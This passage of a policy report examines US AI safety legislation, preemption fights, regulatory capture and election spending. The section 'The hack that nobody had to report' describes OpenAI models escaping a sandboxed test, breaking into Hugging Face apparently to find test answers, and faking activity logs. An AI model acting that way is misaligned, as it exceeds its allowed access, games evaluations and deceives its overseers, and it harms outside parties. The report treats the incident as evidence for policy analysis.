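- Assessments of risk from models that a company uses only internally became confidential.
- Developers would have to report some kinds of incident only if someone was actually harmed.

The Assembly approved this version by 45 votes to 7, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The table compares it with the bill he had vetoed.

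| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
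| Safety plan | Required, with reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Required and public; the developer decides what it promises and must keep to it |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Full shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk | Within 15 days, mostly only after actual harm; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
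| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors who work on safety | Employees who work on safety |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The difference in penalties grows with the cost of training the model. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047 allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to its main duties.

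The whistleblower clause protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) emphasises how few people qualify after the late amendments. The clause does not protect an engineer who trains models and notices a danger by chance, although California's general labour law still covers staff who report a breach of law. The clause also excludes contractors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that AI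 companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of flaws, so the exclusion leaves out some of the people most likely to find a problem.

### Numbers of supporters and size of budgets

SB 53 was weakened before it passed, even though the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) listed nearly 50 supporters and only eight opponents. The supporters included the state's union federation, the service workers' union SEIU and the Iron Workers, although the unions' priority that year was bills on AI in the workplace. Many of the other supporters were small AI safety groups. The opponents, which included the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, represent a large part of the state's economy, and they got most of the benefit of the September cuts to the bill despite losing the vote.

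California's lobbying filings, like federal ones, don't break spending down by bill, so they don't show how much each side spent on SB 53. Comparing total spending would help little, because the Chamber of Commerce lobbies on hundreds of bills a year and a safety group on a handful. The filings also don't show how many of a group's staff worked on a bill.

The California Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to enforce SB 53 against companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on training a single model. It warned that it could not do the work without new funding.

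### New York starts stronger and ends close to California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote the bill. An AI industry super PAC later opposed Bores when he ran for Congress. Like SB 1047, the bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Meta opposed it through groups such as Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which also opposed SB 53.

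New York governors can sign a bill as it stands, veto it, or, by informal practice, sign it on condition that legislators pass agreed changes the following year. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of the RAISE Act's text with SB 53's, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she threatened a veto if legislators refused. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry.

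Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the agreed amendments in March 2026. The amended law drops the ban on releasing dangerous models, caps penalties at $1 million and $3 million, and covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But legislators kept some terms that go beyond California's. Developers must disclose their owners and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, so it could tighten the law without another vote in the legislature, which California's attorney general cannot do. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

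SB 53 therefore did some harm that its sponsors probably didn't intend. Once California had a weaker law, Hochul could offer it as an alternative to New York's stronger bill. In the four-step test, this counts toward h, the new harm subtracted from a campaign's result. The harm may be small, because a governor who wanted a weaker bill could have found other ways to get one.

### Illinois adds audits

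Illinois built on California's text with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 after the state's House of Representatives passed it unanimously. The law resembles those of California and New York but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed their own safety frameworks. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of the law takes effect in 2027, but the framework and audit requirements don't begin until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

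OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill while trade groups criticised it, Particle News reported. A large developer with a compliance team can afford an audit more easily than its smaller rivals can, and it may prefer similar state laws to very different ones. But Anthropic later circulated a draft federal bill that would override most of the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the podcaster Rob Wiblin.

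*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed by June 2026, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. We would expect this pattern if companies can block what they strongly oppose, but also if legislators found existing practice a sensible place to start.

### What developers published under the law

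SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, when they add safeguards, how they protect their models from theft and how they handle incidents. They must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

Companies were already doing much of this. They began to publish such frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The bill's sponsors had told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". This was a good argument for passing the bill,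 but it also suggests that p₂, the chance that a rule changes conduct, is low.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five large developers had issued fuller frameworks as US and European deadlines approached, but that some of these lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The institute campaigns for stricter laws and supported SB 53, so it has a reason to find fault. The European deadlines also make it hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to California's law.

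A more important change is that a large developer can now face a penalty for breaking the promises in its own framework. The first public test came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that this misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026.

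That dispute shows a weakness in laws that enforce a company's own promises. A developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less or by making vague promises that are hard to break. SB 53 lets companies weaken their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause development if they came close to certain dangers. The law did not prevent these changes, though competition could explain them just as well as the law could.

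Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, complained at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Outsiders can read the published frameworks, but the incident reports are confidential. The state's first summary of those reports is due in January 2027.

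### The hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and attacked another company. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models ran in an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own models.

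SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report the hack to California. The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require a death, an injury or other harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade control or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The hack arguably fit the fourth category, since investigators found that the models had faked parts of their activity logs, and the test was about hacking, not deception. But an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

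This gap results from the September 2025 cuts, which limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. SB 1047's wider definition covered a failure of technical controls, or a model acting on its own initiative, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack, and he is probably right, although OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had risen. The cuts, made to satisfy opponents, therefore limited what the state could learn.

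It is less clear that a mandatory report would have made anyone safer. OpenAI disclosed the hack itself, and a report to the state would have been confidential. But OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, so a duty to report early warnings might have brought in the state before the attack. Audits might also have helped. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated, but only because OpenAI let them. They examined 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

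The hack changed the politics within weeks. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called for SB 53 to cover serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September Newsom signed two bills that set standards for outside AI auditors. He also ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to require a shutdown switch, outside evaluators and wider incident reporting. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of these measures were in the bill he had vetoed. The timing suggests that the incident influenced Newsom more than two years of lobbying had, but the campaign for SB 1047 had produced draft provisions that officials could reuse.

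### Was the weaker law the better one?

Defenders of SB 53 argue that legislators in 2025 knew too little to write detailed safety rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says that acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Defenders argue that a disclosure law eases this dilemma because it produces evidence for better laws later and lets companies change their methods as the technology changes. SB 53 also passed, and New York and Illinois copied much of it, while SB 1047 never became law. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs stronger evaluation and fuller incident reports. Some of them have a stake in the approach. Cuéllar co-led the report behind SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic, and another co-author now works for the office that collects the incident reports.

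*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) goes further and opposes nearly all laws aimed at a particular technology. It argues that legislators can't predict how a technology will develop, that large companies tend to capture the rules, and that general law on fraud, injury and property already covers most harms. The response to the Hugging Face hack gives this view some support. SB 53 required no report, but a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI under ordinary consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. However, general law mostly works after the damage is done. It can compensate the victims of a data breach, but a lawsuit is little use after an event that kills thousands of people or bankrupts the company responsible.

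Supporters of the stronger bill reply that the delay did harm. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, argued that mandatory audits could have been under way before the hack. Both claims are guesses about a law that never took effect, and the companies might have fought it in court or complied in form only. Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna, who had also signed the letter to Newsom, still don't regret opposing the bill, and Khanna maintains that regulation should be federal.

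The argument from evidence is also weaker than it looked in 2025. SB 53 was mainly meant to inform governments about dangerous behaviour by AI models, and it failed to do so in the first big case because it defined an incident too narrowly. A disclosure law could have used a wider definition without imposing any technical standard on developers, so there were options besides SB 1047 and the version that Newsom signed. The July 2025 draft of SB 53, with later audits, protection for contractors and a broader duty to report, would have kept most of the flexibility that defenders value. It is unknown whether Newsom would have signed it.

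## Congress and the White House: the fight to override state AI laws

Federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. A federal statute may replace state rules altogether, or it may set a minimum and let stricter state laws survive, which is called floor preemption. One broad preemption clause would undo the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and stop other states from copying them, which would suit a company that dislikes those laws. Industry groups and the Trump administration sought such a clause from 2025 onwards, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed one.

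### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most others need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But Senate rules exclude provisions from budget bills if they have little to do with money, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made the moratorium a condition for states to receive federal broadband funds.

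Groups that seldom work together united against the proposal, which would have suspended state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing power over their own states. Child-safety groups wanted to keep state laws on deepfakes and chatbots, unions wanted to keep those on AI at work, and AI safety groups still hoped to pass SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed the freeze. In a *New York Times* essay, he urged Congress to write transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

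On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill. Even Cruz voted to remove it once it had clearly failed, so the margin makes the outcome look more certain than it was. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, its opponents needed only four Republicans. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed to a five-year version but withdrew her support just before the vote. Pressure on a few senators may therefore have decided the outcome, which makes this one of the likelier cases of a campaign making a large difference.

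### Orders, lawsuits and letters

The White House then tried to restrain the states without Congress. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot itself cancel a state law, so this one relied on lawsuits and funding. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge states' AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the funding in a federal broadband programme. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the president has no authority to cancel state laws.

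White House officials also lobbied state legislators directly. In Utah, Republican representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53, which cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back.

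On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It proposed no new regulator and relied on existing agencies and industry-led standards, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Blackburn circulated a stricter draft, with a duty of care for chatbot developers, so Republicans disagreed about what should replace the state laws as well as whether to replace them. The law firm Proskauer thought the framework's sweeping preemption would be hard to enact and cited the 99–1 vote as the best evidence.

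The administration came closest to a victory in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued to block it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. Butler's group complained that the new law removed many of the safety and testing requirements.

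The lawsuits may have led Colorado to cut back the law without either plaintiff having to prove its case. But Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it once, so they might have cut it back anyway. Coloradans lost protection against deployment harm rather than catastrophic risk, which the Act did not address.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. In the proposal, the FTC argued that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, meaning that federal law overrides it even though Congress never said so. A policy statement tells the public how an agency reads the law but does not bind courts. By the end of November, no court had ruled on the theory.

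### The case for a single rule

The industry's main argument for preemption is that complying with many different state laws is expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

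At a debate on 1 December 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information companies would need to do so. He also warned of heavy costs for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

These are reasonable complaints about state technology law in general, but they are weak reasons to override the laws on frontier AI. Those laws put their main duties on a few very large companies, and the three states use similar text. The leading federal bill would also preserve state laws protecting minors, so the conflict over age verification could remain.

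### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried for months to find a Democrat who would support preemption. The Institute for Law & AI says he finally persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who was alarmed by the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. On 4 June 2026 they published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026).

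The draft bill met broad opposition. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, and the conservative Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter". Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) described resistance among progressives in Trahan's state. Public Citizen, a consumer group quoted by Insurance Journal (2026), objected that the draft would leave oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to protect people from AI. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that technology companies would use the clause to attack state laws in court.

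In July Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's rules on frontier models into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its duties are arranged in tiers, and each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. The table is based on the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

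| Tier | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimums; undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Hire a federally licensed organisation to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

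The top tier would be much stricter than the state laws. Under Illinois law, an auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. The federal verifier would also judge whether the framework is good enough, by asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

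In exchange, Section 9 would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the section's targets. States would have kept their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI and laws protecting minors. The clause was narrower than the June version, although the summary mentions no three-year limit.

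The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) had defended the June draft by saying that state attorneys general could help enforce it, so the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". But the attorneys general could enforce only the federal rules. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), quoted by Capitol Releases, called the July bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked that state laws stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation.

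Large US frontier developers already do business in California and have to follow its law, so a federal version adds little coverage. The FRONTIER Act would help by creating powers that no state has, especially the power to halt a model. Its drawback is that it would prevent some state laws. California began work on wider incident reporting within weeks of the Hugging Face hack, and the July clause would probably have blocked that work if it had already been in force.

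### From a ceiling to a floor

Trahan removed much of this drawback on 19 November 2026, when she published a new summary that replaced the clause with floor preemption, under which the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

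A federal floor could be hard to apply because it may be unclear whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, New York's 72 hours would clearly be more protective, but a state might require faster reports of fewer kinds of incident, or stricter audits of fewer companies. Someone would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single clauses, and companies could sue over that decision. A floor also gives industry little of the uniformity it wanted, which removes its main reason to support the bill.

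Trahan made the change after the midterms of 3 November strengthened her position. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the next Congress. AI companies and their investors had spent heavily through super PACs to elect supporters of a national rule. Trahan may now go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes.

The bill had not moved beyond its referral to committee by September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it expires with the current Congress in early January 2027. Trahan would then have to reintroduce it. Even with the new majorities, Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they would need two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. So the election makes broad preemption less likely but doesn't give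 Democrats the votes to pass a strict federal law alone.

In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, had a separate bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Newsquawk (2026) relayed an account from anonymous sources that the three later came close to a deal, but that disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold.

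### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported. On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating privately to congressional offices. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

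The draft would require the largest developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

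The government could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses similar figures, but the two bills differ in how a halt would work.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could order a company to stop developing, releasing or using a model if, for example, an evaluator found that it could help amateurs make a dangerous virus. If the danger left no time for notice, the order could take effect immediately on a preliminary finding and last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only based on new findings. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify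 the order, and could then go to court.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to issue an order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the department would need a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings, and that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model running.

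| | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who halts a model | Secretary of commerce | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| When a court is involved | After the order, if the developer appeals | Before the order |
| Outside evaluators | Licensed by Commerce | Self-certified and registered with Commerce |
| Later federal rules | Commerce may set standards | Almost no power to set standards |
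| State powers removed | New duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar, plus the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, collects reactions to the draft. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, said it made him "viscerally angry". He argued that it would leave people less protected than existing law does, because it would take powers away from state courts and make federal orders hard to get. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered, but thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, argued that the draft failed a condition Anthropic had set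 in its own June framework, which opposed preemption unless a federal law matched the framework's strongest measures.

Calvin and Bores both had state laws to defend, but comparing the draft with the FRONTIER Act largely supports them. The best argument for the draft is that presidents can abuse a power to shut down companies. In June 2026 the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Bullock accepted that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit such a power. The risk of abuse could justify an early court hearing, but it doesn't explain the self-certified evaluators or the limits on state courts. The draft was also better than the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including evaluators' access to information and companies' security.

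Anthropic conceded some points. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and ensuring that companies can shut down a model. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) quotes the rest of his reply. Cimino defended a court's role as a guard against abuse but accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He noted that the thresholds came from California law and said it was probably time to reconsider them. He also pointed out that the draft required companies to report a model that breaks containment and reaches outside systems. That requirement would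 have covered the Hugging Face hack, which SB 53 did not cover, although the hack was far too small to justify a halt.

On 30 November Amodei went much further. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he called for a federal minimum that states could exceed and for mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed evaluators. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones, and a power to block training when a model's abilities exceed its safeguards. In six weeks Anthropic's public position had changed from overriding state laws to accepting stricter ones. The criticism may have caused this change, but so may the election, since a Democratic Congress was unlikely to pass the October version.

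### Is this regulatory capture?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire their own regulation and shape it for their benefit. Mancur Olson's work on collective action explains how they can do this in a democracy. Suppose a rule is worth $50 million to one company and costs 100 million customers a dollar each. The customers lose twice what the company gains, but the company has a strong reason to pay lobbyists to defend the rule, while few customers will write a letter to save a dollar. Dickinson draws on both theories to warn that large companies tend to capture the rules.

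Kevin Wei and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which they interviewed 17 AI policy experts. The experts worried that companies would secure weak rules, no rules, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned companies' influence over academic research. The interviews show what informed people suspected in 2024, before the moratorium fight and the 2026 elections, but they can't show how often such influence worked.

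Critics also make the opposite accusation, that big developers want strict rules because smaller competitors can't afford to comply. OpenAI gave this suspicion some support in 2023 when, according to CSIS, it openly advocated licences for powerful models. A developer that already had a licence might have benefited if newcomers struggled to get one.

The charge of blocking rivals does not fit Anthropic's October draft well. Under the company's June framework, which the draft was meant to translate into law, the rules would cover only developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research, so start-ups would be exempt. The draft's most criticised parts protect large developers from the government rather than from smaller rivals, so the older worry about weak rules fits it better. The charge is more plausible for Amodei's proposals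 to stop exports of chips to Chinese companies and restrict distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some AI researchers suspect that Anthropic's real aim is a US ban on open-weight Chinese models, which compete with its own. The chip and distillation limits could also reduce military misuse, so their benefit to Anthropic's business doesn't prove that profit is the motive.

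A rule that suits a company does not prove capture either, because the rule may also serve the public, as the political scientist Daniel Carpenter points out. To show capture, a researcher would need evidence that the company changed the rule and that the change harmed the public. The late cuts to SB 53 come fairly close to meeting that standard, since legislators made them to satisfy opponents, and the cuts later left the state without a report on the Hugging Face hack.

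### Who gives regulators evidence

If companies send an agency far more technical material than anyone else, officials may come to see the problem as the companies do, which is one form of regulatory capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in public comments to US federal agencies. They gathered comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI from 10 agencies, and 2,664 remained after they removed duplicates, form letters and comments shorter than two pages. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked the results against 101 hand-labelled documents.

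Businesses cited less evidence than most other organisations. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and civil society groups more than three times as often. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, perhaps because companies leave the legal argument to them.

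Citing one's own work was common in every type of organisation, but 38 commenters, 5% of the total, produced 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen of those 38 were civil society groups. About 42% of citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter.

Tran and colleagues conclude that little supports the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. This is a fair reading, but citations are a narrow measure of information. A developer can describe unpublished tests of its own models without citing anything, and the agency may have no other way to learn about them. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, in the press and before congressional committees.

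The study also could not measure whether the evidence changed any rule, because many of the 40 proceedings have not yet produced a rule. Research on other federal rules suggests that good evidence may not be enough to change them. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments only to show a court that they considered them. An agency may therefore cite a safety group's well-sourced comment without changing the rule.

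## Super PACs in the 2026 US elections

In 2026 the dispute in Congress over a national AI rule spread to the congressional elections. Two super PAC networks did most of the spending. Leading the Future wants a national framework that overrides state AI laws, and Public First wants stricter safeguards.

### What the money is meant to do

Election spending can change who sits in the legislature, and a new member can vote, draft bills and perhaps join the committee that handles AI. But one of the 535 members of Congress rarely decides anything, so the spending's effect on the other members can matter more. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks the spending, told NPR that a single junior member would probably have little influence on AI law, but that the winning side would use its victories as "a threat towards other candidates" (WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm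 elections* (2026)).

The cryptocurrency industry tried this in 2024. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent more than $40 million opposing Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost his seat. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* describes the attack as a warning to other politicians not to cross the industry. Leading the Future uses the same method and some of the same people. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, is also a spokesperson for Fairshake, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

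Money can also reassure legislators. Public First co-founder Brad Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards" (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) doubted that the crypto method would work for AI. Only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, while anger about AI was growing quickly among voters of both parties.

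### Who paid

Leading the Future began in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). NOTUS reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The four gave about $75 million of the $76 million that the main super PAC had reported raising by mid-October 2026.

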